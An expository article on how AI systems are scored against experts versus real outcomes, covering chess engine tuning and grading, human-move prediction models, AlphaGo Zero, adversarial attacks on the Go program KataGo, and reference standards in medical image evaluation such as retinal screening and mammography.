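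In the longer version of the study, Gomboc and colleagues traced the problem to their sample. Annotators tend to comment in a player's favor just after that player has moved, and Black was to move in 99% of the positions marked as winning for White. Some symbols were also much more common than others, so tuning could raise tau by improving agreement on the common ones while worsening it on the rare ones. When the researchers repeated the run with equal numbers of positions for each symbol and each side to move, the harmful interaction disappeared. But they also shortened the searches, so the new sample may not be the only reason.

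Even with the balanced sample, tuning for agreement didn't improve the program. Over 3,200 iterations, the tuned version averaged 47.7% against the original in 60-game matches. A match before tuning, with the same weights on both sides, ended 53.3% to 46.7%, which indicates how noisy these scores are.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. A program can learn peculiarities of its training positions, and tau would then rise on those positions but fall on new ones. Gomboc and colleagues suggest checking this with a separate set of positions. If tau rose there too while play got worse, overfitting could not explain the result, and the problem would be in the human judgments or in tau itself.

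A position that is good for a grandmaster isn't always good for a program. Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, had penalized positions with many blocked pawns because people handle them better than the program does. The annotators had no reason to mark such positions down, and late in the balanced run the penalty began to shrink. The penalty made sense for a program that mostly played people online, even though it made the evaluations less accurate by the annotators' standard. The change had no visible effect in the matches, as expected when both sides handle blocked positions equally badly.

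### Match play and endgame tables

Engine developers now rely mostly on game results. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new neural network for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing itself. The new network added more than 100 Elo points in 2,000-game matches between versions of Leela with the new and old networks. By comparison, Stockfish, widely considered the strongest program, gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

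In match play, unusual moves count in an engine's favor only if they help it win games, but testing this way takes a lot of computation. An engine 10 Elo points stronger than its opponent has an expected score of only 51.4%, and if a third of the games are draws, it takes about 3,000 games to distinguish that from an even result. The Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year.

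For positions with few pieces, endgame tables can also show which moves were good. These tables list the result of every legal move under perfect play, which programs compute by working backward from positions where the game is over. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to grade Leela's moves in endings with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so the grade did not depend on whether a human would have played the move.

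In 1.58 million positions with king and queen against king and rook, an early, weak version of Leela's network made 141,104 mistakes when it chose moves without searching ahead. A much stronger version made 4,011. With a search of 400 simulations per move, the weak network made 3,750 mistakes and the strong one 46. These are counts of actual errors, so they show how far each version is from perfect play as well as which is better.

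The same ending is an early example of a justified disagreement. Players used to believe that the side with the rook had to keep it close to its king, so that the queen couldn't attack both and win the rook. As Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, computers showed that the rook could often leave the king and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978, Ken Thompson, whose program Belle had a complete table of the ending, challenged grandmaster Walter Browne to win it against the machine. The rules allowed Browne 50 moves to capture the rook. He failed at the first attempt, but after extensive study he succeeded at the second, on the fiftieth move.

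A score based on agreement with expert advice would have marked Belle's best defensive moves as errors. The measure that Haque and colleagues used gives these moves no credit either, because every defense eventually loses. Even a perfect reference standard can miss a real difference in skill if moves are scored only by their effect on the final result. To credit the better defense, an evaluator also needs the tables' record of how long each move delays defeat.

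Endgame tables are also limited by their size. Complete tables for up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes in one format, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

### When engines grade people

Once programs had become as strong as leading players, researchers began to reverse the comparison. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used Crafty to grade fourteen world champions on their moves in championship matches. For each move they recorded how much it lost by the program's reckoning:

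loss = E(program's preferred move) − E(move played)

José Raúl Capablanca ranked first among the champions by average loss. This measure is more forgiving than a count of matching moves, since a player loses nothing for choosing a different move that the program rates as equally good. But if a player finds a better move that the program has missed, it still counts as a loss, just as an engine scored by its agreement with grandmasters is penalized for improving on their moves.

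Readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than many of the champions it was used to judge. The original article, ChessBase's *Computers choose*, replied that small errors would average out over more than 37,000 positions. That argument holds for errors that affect all players alike, but not if the program consistently undervalues one player's style.

Guid, Perez and Bratko examined the objection in 2008, and a later article, Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, adds results from three stronger programs. Every program, at every search depth, ranked Capablanca above Max Euwe and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz. Guid and Bratko conclude that a program doesn't have to be stronger than the players to rank them sensibly. Their evidence supports this for players who are far apart in skill, but the ranking of closer rivals depended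 more on the program. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov, while Rybka 3 reversed the order and rated Bobby Fischer much more highly than Crafty had.

Agreement among programs is not conclusive, because programs can share a bias, as experts can. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that average loss measures a player's distance from the program, not the player's errors, and that developers may have trained the program on some players' games. A program tuned like Deep Thought would tend to favor the grandmasters whose moves it had learned to prefer. Players also face different positions. Guid and Bratko caution that Capablanca's style led to simpler positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid.

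Using a program as the reference standard requires evidence from outside its own evaluations, and game results provide some. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes how Jean-Marc Alliot used Stockfish on a supercomputer to grade 26,000 games by world champions, assuming that Stockfish's moves were almost perfect. That assumption is much safer for a program that reliably beats the best humans than it was for Crafty, though winning games doesn't prove that every evaluation is right. Researchers can also check the grades against the players' results. Guid and Bratko cite work by Guy Haworth, Kenneth Regan and Giuseppe Di Fatta in which skill estimates based on computer analysis distinguished players in different Elo ranges.

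### Maia: matching people on purpose

Sometimes people want a program that plays as they do, for instance to practice against or to show learners the mistakes that players at their level tend to make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia for this purpose. Maia uses an adapted version of Leela's neural network, trained on human games from the website Lichess, with a separate model for each of nine rating levels from 1100 to 1900. Because the goal is to play as people do, the share of human moves that the program predicts correctly is the right score.

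Maia predicted up to 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela and 33–41% for Stockfish, depending on how far ahead Stockfish searched and whose moves it was predicting. Higher accuracy did not mean stronger play. The Maia model trained on players rated around 1100 reached 50.8%, about ten points more than Stockfish at its strongest setting in the test. Letting Maia search ahead, which normally makes a program stronger, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

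Stockfish's strongest setting predicted even weak players' moves better than most of its weaker settings did. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the study chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Many positions have several good moves, which is another reason a low agreement rate is poor evidence of mistakes.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaces the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings into account, and compares it with the older programs on players at three levels.

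| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 15 plies | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Models have improved since then largely by using more information about the game. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on whole sequences of moves and reached 55.7%. On the same test positions, Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 (2026) reached 57.1%, and Maia-2 reached 52.0%. *Otter* (2026), which uses the clock and the history of the game, reports 55.2% on a different set of games, compared with 47.6% for a version without that information.

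Allie's results also show that this score is only loosely related to playing strength. Adding a small amount of search raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 55.9%, but enabled it to play evenly with grandmaster-level opponents, even though it had learned only from human games.

No model can predict close to 100% of players' moves. If players in a certain position choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%, the best possible predictor is right 60% of the time. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of individual style. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on particular players' games raised average accuracy by only 0.5%.

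Playing too well counts as an error by this standard. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compares two versions of a model, one of which could see the players' clocks. It uses Stockfish to measure how much each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of their time left. In those low-time positions, the version that couldn't see the clocks lost 14.9 less per move than people did. The version that could see them came within 1.4 of the human average.

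A larger version with the clock predicted 56.8% of moves on a test set that included very fast games and time trouble, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3. Most of that lead came from conditions that Maia-3's developers had left out of its training. Under the developers' own test conditions, the lead was 0.4 percentage points.

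## Go: predicting professional moves and winning games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and captures any stones they surround completely. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a neural network trained in 2014 to predict the next move in human games. The dataset contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server.

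On positions held out of training, the network's first choice matched the expert's move 55% of the time. Huang, a strong player ranked 6 dan, matched 52% of the moves on a random sample of positions, give or take 5.8 points. The expert's move was among the network's top ten choices 94% of the time.

The researchers also had each network play GnuGo, an older program, by choosing its most probable move without looking ahead.

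| Player | Expert moves matched | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, small | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, larger | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey's 8-layer network | 44.4% | 86% |
| Huang | 52% | 100% |

Among the team's own networks, agreement and playing strength rose together. But the network that Clark and Storkey had built independently won about as often as the 6-layer one while matching far fewer moves. Clark and Storkey had left out how recently each stone was played, an input that is very useful for predicting people's moves, because they thought it would make the network play worse. Maddison and colleagues didn't test that idea.

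### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo was first trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favors or that have turned out well so far in the search. The move it then picks is usually better than the network's first choice. After many such games, training adjusts the network to prefer the moves that the search picked and to predict who won. The updated network guides the next round of games only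 if it wins more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best version. Neither the training nor these matches take agreement with human players into account.

For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in KGS games and gave it a similar search. They then tested the networks without search on a separate collection of professional games. "Blocks" indicates the size of the network.

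| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was the best at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was initially trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

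An evaluator who ranked the first two networks by agreement would have chosen the much weaker player. The measure did rank the two self-play networks correctly, since the larger, stronger one matched more professional moves. Agreement failed when one system had learned to imitate people and the other had not. The gap in agreement might have been wider if the human-trained network had learned from professionals. It was trained on amateur games, and it matched 60.4% of moves in amateur games it had not seen.

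The last column of the table uses an *outcome label*, a reference answer taken from what later happened instead of from an expert's opinion. The error is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of winning and the result, with a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Always estimating 50% gives an error of 0.25. The human-trained network's error was 0.043 lower than that, and the smaller self-play network's was 0.073 lower. In a manuscript version, the researchers wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting the outcomes of professional games. Their table shows the opposite, and in the version published in *Nature*, the claim is about predicting "moves" instead of outcomes.

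The self-play networks chose professionals' moves less often but predicted the outcomes of professionals' games more accurately. Part of this advantage may come from the training setup. Silver and colleagues gave outcomes only a hundredth of the usual weight when training the network that learned from human games, to keep it from overfitting.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. In another experiment in the same paper, merging the two slightly lowered accuracy in predicting professional moves, so anyone choosing between the designs by that measure would have rejected the change. But merging them also reduced the error in predicting winners and added about 600 Elo points, a lead that means an expected score of 97% under the Elo formula.

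Part of the 600 points came from speed. The programs had five seconds per move, and a merged network does both tasks at once, which leaves more time for search. Move prediction accuracy doesn't reflect this advantage because it measures only the network's first choice. Silver and colleagues thought the more important benefit was that learning both tasks together gave the network a more general representation of the game.

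### Do professionals err on half their moves?

AlphaGo Zero predicts professional moves with an accuracy of about 50%. In a blog post, Gavin Leech argued that because the program plays far better than any human and would choose a different move half the time, even the best humans must play suboptimal moves at least half the time. Go is also unusually easy to learn from, with few rules and fast, objective feedback, so Leech concluded that experts in more complex fields probably make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

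In Go, as in chess, a position can have several equally good moves. Suppose 40% of positions have a single best move and the other 60% have six. Two perfect players who choose at random among the best moves will agree in 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/6 = 50% of positions, though neither makes a mistake. If AlphaGo Zero always chose a best move, its rate of disagreement with professionals would be an upper limit on the professionals' error rate, not a lower limit, because every matching move would be right and some of the others would be too.

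The network doesn't always choose a best move. Leech combines the strength of the full program with the choices of the network alone. The 40-block version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. So some of the disagreements are probably the network's mistakes.

A large gap in strength also doesn't require frequent errors. Suppose a professional plays 100 moves in a game, and each has an independent 2% chance of being a mistake that loses the game against a much stronger program. The chance of making no such mistake is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The program would therefore win at least 87% of games, even though 98% of the professional's moves were sound on average.

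Real moves aren't independent, as Leech pointed out in the comments under his post. A move may be good only as part of a particular plan, so a professional and a program can disagree for several moves in a row because they're following different but equally good plans. Finding the actual error rate requires estimating how much each move lost, as Guid and Bratko did for chess champions.

### Move 37 and what professionals did next

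The best-known disagreement between a Go program and human experts was over move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals would normally have considered too high. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. DeepMind said AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

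AlphaGo won the game, and opinion of the move changed. Scientific American reported that An Young-gil, an 8-dan professional, singled out the move shortly after the match as "rare and intriguing". A DeepMind spokesperson later called such moments a glimpse of AlphaGo's creativity.

AlphaGo may well have been right to disagree with experts on move 37, but neither the win nor the praise proves it. The win depended on all of AlphaGo's moves, and the praise came from people who knew the result. AlphaGo also surprised commentators in the fourth game, which Lee won, and in that game it had made a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, traced the mistake to move 79 and said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances didn't drop until around move 87.

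Later programs make a better test possible, although their greater strength alone can't settle what move 37 was worth. Researchers could have a strong program play many games from the position before move 37, half starting with AlphaGo's move and half with the one professionals expected. The difference in results would measure the move's worth, at least between players of that strength.

Professionals have since adopted many moves from Go programs. For example, they now often invade a corner early in the game at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, which they used to consider premature. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a strong open-source program, to estimate the quality of 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Professionals' moves improved after AlphaGo appeared.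 Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good play.

If professionals copy a move because a program wins with it, their choice adds little evidence that the move is good beyond the program's wins. Grading the professionals with KataGo has a similar problem. Many of them study with programs like KataGo, so their scores could rise partly because they've picked up its tendencies, good or bad.

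*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also relies on KataGo. The study measures the tension in a position by trying out extra moves and recording how much they change KataGo's forecast of who will control each part of the board. The overall pattern remained stable when KataGo searched ten times as much. This rules out one source of noise, but not a bias that KataGo has at every level of search.

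Adoption is better evidence if players who take up a move then win more often than similar players who don't, or if they can work out why the old objection to it was wrong. Even then, it's an incomplete test. Professionals may avoid a good move because it needs precise follow-up that only a program can manage. Adoption also changes the reference standard, so a program's agreement with professionals goes up once they play its moves, even if the program hasn't changed.

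During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, then came to prefer previously unknown variants. For example, after 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a 3-3 invasion also common among professionals, but it later switched to a new variation. Its measured agreement with professionals would have fallen with that switch, although the program was still getting stronger.

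### Beating KataGo

Win rates avoid this problem, but they can hide serious mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what worked against KataGo in particular.

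The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule restricting when KataGo may pass stopped the attack completely.

The second attack was harder to stop. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much it searches. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

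The attacking program is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No Elo ratings can fit all three results. The program's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its losses to amateurs put it far below KataGo.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with.

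KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions that involved the ring attack. The original attacker then lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended version, and its win rate went back up to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. Finally, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness. The table lists results for versions of the ring attack.

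| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The two defenses that trained KataGo against attacks also worked well against the attacks used in that training. But new attackers kept finding variants, often with a small fraction of the computing power put into the program they beat. One found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attacker won 91% of games against the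 December 2023 version at 512 visits.

One standard Tseng and colleagues set was that a program should not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid. None of the defended programs met it. People find the variants of the ring attack about equally easy to handle, and an experienced player can easily teach a novice to defend against them.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these attacks. A mistake lowers a program's win rate only if the opponent takes advantage of it. When a program plays itself, its opponent misjudges the same positions and may not take advantage of the mistake. Playing other programs may not help enough, because they can share the weakness, just as experts can share an error. People have used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

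Averaging makes the mistake even harder to see. If one opponent in 1,000 used the ring attack and the rest played normally, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator could find the mistake by training an attacker, as Wang and colleagues did, or by looking for contradictions in the program's evaluations.

Human judgment could also help evaluators choose which positions to investigate. A human expert looking at one of the ring positions could see that KataGo was in danger while KataGo still put its chance of winning above 99%. Playing the position out would show that the expert was right. KataGo is far better than the expert over a whole game, so it would be a mistake to score it by how often they agree, but in those positions their disagreement reveals an error that had not shown up in thousands of ordinary wins.

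## Medical images: from one doctor's reading to what later happened to the patient

Players can settle a disputed Go position by playing it out. The closest equivalent for a disputed medical image is to examine the patient's tissue, or to wait and see whether the disease appears. Many studies of image-reading software instead treat doctors' readings of the image as the correct answer. The software can get credit for correctly disagreeing with those doctors only if it is scored against the tissue or the later outcome.

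### Voting and discussion in diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to vision loss. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Patients need closer follow-up once it is moderate, so screening programs mainly aim to find eyes that have reached that level.

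Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs and tested it on two other sets. Eight ophthalmologists graded the larger test set, and seven graded the smaller one, which came from France. An image counted as referable if at least half of its graders saw moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of swelling near the center of the retina. On the larger set, the network found 90.3% of the referable images and cleared 98.1% of the rest. At a more sensitive setting, it found 97.5% and cleared 93.4%.

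The eight ophthalmologists who graded each image agreed much less about diseased eyes than about healthy ones. They were unanimous on only 19.6% of the images judged referable by majority vote. At least one dissented on 14.4% of the images judged not referable. That is about 1,170 images, more than the 683 judged referable. The network was marked wrong whenever it agreed with an outvoted ophthalmologist, even if that ophthalmologist was right. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that the network may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. Their score couldn't have revealed this, because most of the ophthalmologists grading the images would have missed those signs too.

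*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used adjudication. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they agreed. The study kept their initial grades, so the grades produced by a vote can be compared with those the same three people reached through discussion.

The final grade differed from the majority vote on 113 images and was more severe on 97 of them. The specialists finally graded 210 images as moderate or worse. In the majority vote, they had missed 25 of these (11.9%) and wrongly included 10 others. They had done much worse on mild disease, grading 58 of 125 mild cases as healthy.

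Many of the differences were caused by microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook or mistake for dust on the lens. Three ophthalmologists who had no part in the discussion also graded the images. Their vote differed from the specialists' final grades on 193 of them, and missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 of those differences.

The table shows how well each reader detected moderate or worse disease, with the specialists' final grades as the reference.

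| Reader | Diseased images found | Other images cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Retina specialists' vote | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Ophthalmologists' vote | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Improved network | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The network found 28 more diseased images than the ophthalmologists' vote, but it also raised 92 more false alarms, so its overall accuracy was lower. A screening program may still prefer it, since a patient can go blind if a case is missed, while a false alarm usually means another appointment. Krause and colleagues judged the network about as good as individual doctors after accounting for its more sensitive setting.

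Changing the reference also changed how much progress the networks seemed to have made. The next table gives each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. As before, "diseased" means moderate or worse.

| Network | Against the specialists' vote | Against their final grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.952 | 0.942 |
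| Original design, sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved network | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final network improved on the original design by 0.034 when measured against the vote and by 0.044 against the final grades. The gap was wider for detecting even mild disease, where sharper images raised the AUC by only about 0.01 against the vote but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the final grades. A microaneurysm covers one pixel or less in the original 299-by-299 images and about seven pixels in the sharper ones. The sharper images probably let the network detect lesions that were missed in the vote, so its correct answers counted as errors until the specialists discussed the images. A developer who had only the vote would have had little reason to keep the sharper images.

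During the discussions, the specialists found that the standard definitions left some cases unclear, and they agreed on more precise ones. Some of the 11.9% of grades therefore changed because of the new definitions rather than because someone had noticed a missed lesion. As is usual with adjudication, nobody went back to the images on which all three had agreed from the start.

The results still give a rough idea of how far to trust the earlier score. At its less sensitive setting, Gulshan's network flagged 150 of the 8,105 images that the eight ophthalmologists had cleared, and these counted as false alarms. The discussion found moderate or worse disease in 25 of the 1,618 images that the specialists' vote had cleared. If the eight ophthalmologists missed disease at the same rate, about 125 of the images they cleared were diseased. That would be nearly as many mistakes in the reference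 as false alarms counted against the network, though nobody knows how many of the 125 were among the 150.

### Keeping the experts' doubts

Discussion among doctors produces a single answer even when the image doesn't support one. Dermatologists often give a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what they see, and these lists vary between dermatologists. Standard evaluations reduce the lists to one label per image.

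Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, keep the uncertainty in the experts' lists when they score a system. They use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is and how sure one can be of those probabilities. They then draw many plausible sets of probabilities, score the system against each set and average the scores. A system that agrees with a minority of the experts then gets partial credit instead of none, as it does when Resnick and colleagues score a system against each rater separately.

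On a set of skin images, Stutz and colleagues found that a large share of the reference answers were uncertain and that the standard evaluation method severely overestimated performance. Choosing a different plausible set of reference answers could shift scores by several percentage points. Their own method is little help in evaluating a system that correctly names a condition none of the experts considered.

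### When the system helps to write its own answer key

All of these references come from people, not from the system being tested. In their 2025 commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues criticize a study of dog and cat X-rays in which the reference included the system's own opinion. The study compared commercial AI software with 11 veterinary radiologists on 50 cases and concluded that the software did almost as well as the best of them. It had no surgical or laboratory findings to check against. The correct answer for each finding was the majority opinion of the radiologists who had read the case, fewer than six on average, together with the opinion of the software.

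A program can score higher if it has a vote on the panel whose majority sets the correct answer. Suppose four radiologists and a program judge images so difficult that all five are guessing between "normal" and "abnormal". The radiologists split two against two in 37.5% of cases, and the program then casts the deciding vote and is counted as right. In the other cases, it matches the majority half the time. Its score is 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 69%, while a guesser outside the panel would score 50%.

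Each radiologist on the panel gets the same boost, so the software doesn't necessarily gain an advantage over them. But everyone's score is too high, especially on the hardest images, where it matters most to know who is right. The study also sorted findings into clear and ambiguous ones by the overall level of agreement, which again included the software's answers. Joslyn and colleagues object that a finding could then count as ambiguous just because the software had misread it.

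The bias can also favor the doctors. Each of Gulshan's eight ophthalmologists was scored against a reference that included their own vote, and Krause's specialists were scored against one they had helped produce through discussion. The networks' answers were not used in either reference. An evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving out the answer of whoever is being scored, as the alternative annotator test does. Bias can still enter unnoticed if the experts see the program's answer before giving their own.

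### Biopsies, follow-up and who gets tested

With an outcome label, a system can be scored as correct even when every doctor who looked at the image was wrong. In cancer studies the label usually comes from a biopsy, although a pathologist still has to judge the tissue.

De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, tested whether GPT-4o could tell cancerous and precancerous growths on the surface of the eye from harmless ones. They compared its answers with both the laboratory diagnosis and the consensus of three specialists. The model matched the laboratory diagnosis on 71 of 90 growths, and its kappa with the specialists' consensus was 0.58. The study's counts imply that its kappa with the laboratory diagnosis was also 0.58, but it may have agreed with the specialists and the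 laboratory on different growths. The specialists had also written the case descriptions that the model read alongside the images, which may have pulled its answers toward theirs. The study included only growths with a laboratory diagnosis, so it left out any that doctors had judged not worth removing.

A record of what happened to a patient isn't always an outcome label. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, describe a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted to intensive care, which the hospital decides. If the hospital admits some groups of patients too rarely, a model that learns this pattern will score well.

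In breast screening, doctors' decisions can also affect biopsy labels. A woman without symptoms normally has a biopsy only if a radiologist finds something suspicious on her mammogram, the X-ray used in screening. Suppose ten women have visible cancers. The radiologist spots seven, and a program spots all ten. A year later, biopsies have confirmed the radiologist's seven, and the other three remain undiagnosed. The radiologist appears to have found 100% of the cancers. So does the program, but it also appears to have raised three false alarms. Once the remaining cancers are diagnosed, the radiologist's figure falls to 70%, and the program turns out to have been right about the other three women.

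McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, call this the gatekeeper effect. To reduce it, they counted a mammogram as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer before or around the next screening round, within 39 months in the UK and 27 months in the US. They counted a mammogram as negative only if the woman had a later screening that found no cancer. The radiologists' measured sensitivity fell as the follow-up period grew longer, most sharply when it was extended to include another screening round.

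The UK test set included 25,856 women, 414 of them with cancer. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, the second can see the first's opinion, and a third opinion settles disagreements. The program's specificity was 1.2 points higher than the first radiologist's. Its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 3 points lower to 8.5 points higher. McKinney and colleagues could show only that the program was no more than 5 points worse than either the second radiologist or the final joint decision.

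In the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the program's specificity was 5.7 percentage points higher than the radiologists', and its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher. The program had only the latest mammogram and the woman's age, while the radiologists also had her medical history and earlier images.

Six other US radiologists then read 500 of the same mammograms. Their average AUC was 0.625, against 0.740 for the program. These radiologists hadn't decided who would get a biopsy. The program's lead was about the same with only 12 months of follow-up, at 0.871 against 0.750. It also stayed ahead when it had to mark the right part of the breast as well as flag the right woman. This requirement helps distinguish justified disagreement from luck, because a program could otherwise score well by flagging women at high risk without detecting a tumor.

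### What longer follow-up can and can't fix

Longer follow-up also has problems. The UK test set lost 19% of its cases because the women had no suitable later examination, and women who drop out of screening may differ from those who return. If radiologists miss a cancer again at the next round, the case can still be labeled negative.

Follow-up also picks up cancers that weren't there when the mammogram was taken. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier mammograms for 119 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. Radiologists could see no sign of cancer on 68.9% of them, even in retrospect. Counting such cancers lowers every reader's measured sensitivity. The program's AUC in the UK data was 0.966 with 12 months of follow-up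 and 0.889 with 39 months. These cancers have little effect on a comparison between two readers, though, because cases on which the readers agree don't change the difference between them.

Radiologists can miss a sign that is present in an image. If a program marks the spot where a tumor later appears, a label based on the patient's outcome counts the mark as correct, even if a panel of radiologists saw nothing there. For this reason, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a more demanding test than cancers found at screening, which by definition some radiologist has already suspected. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women.

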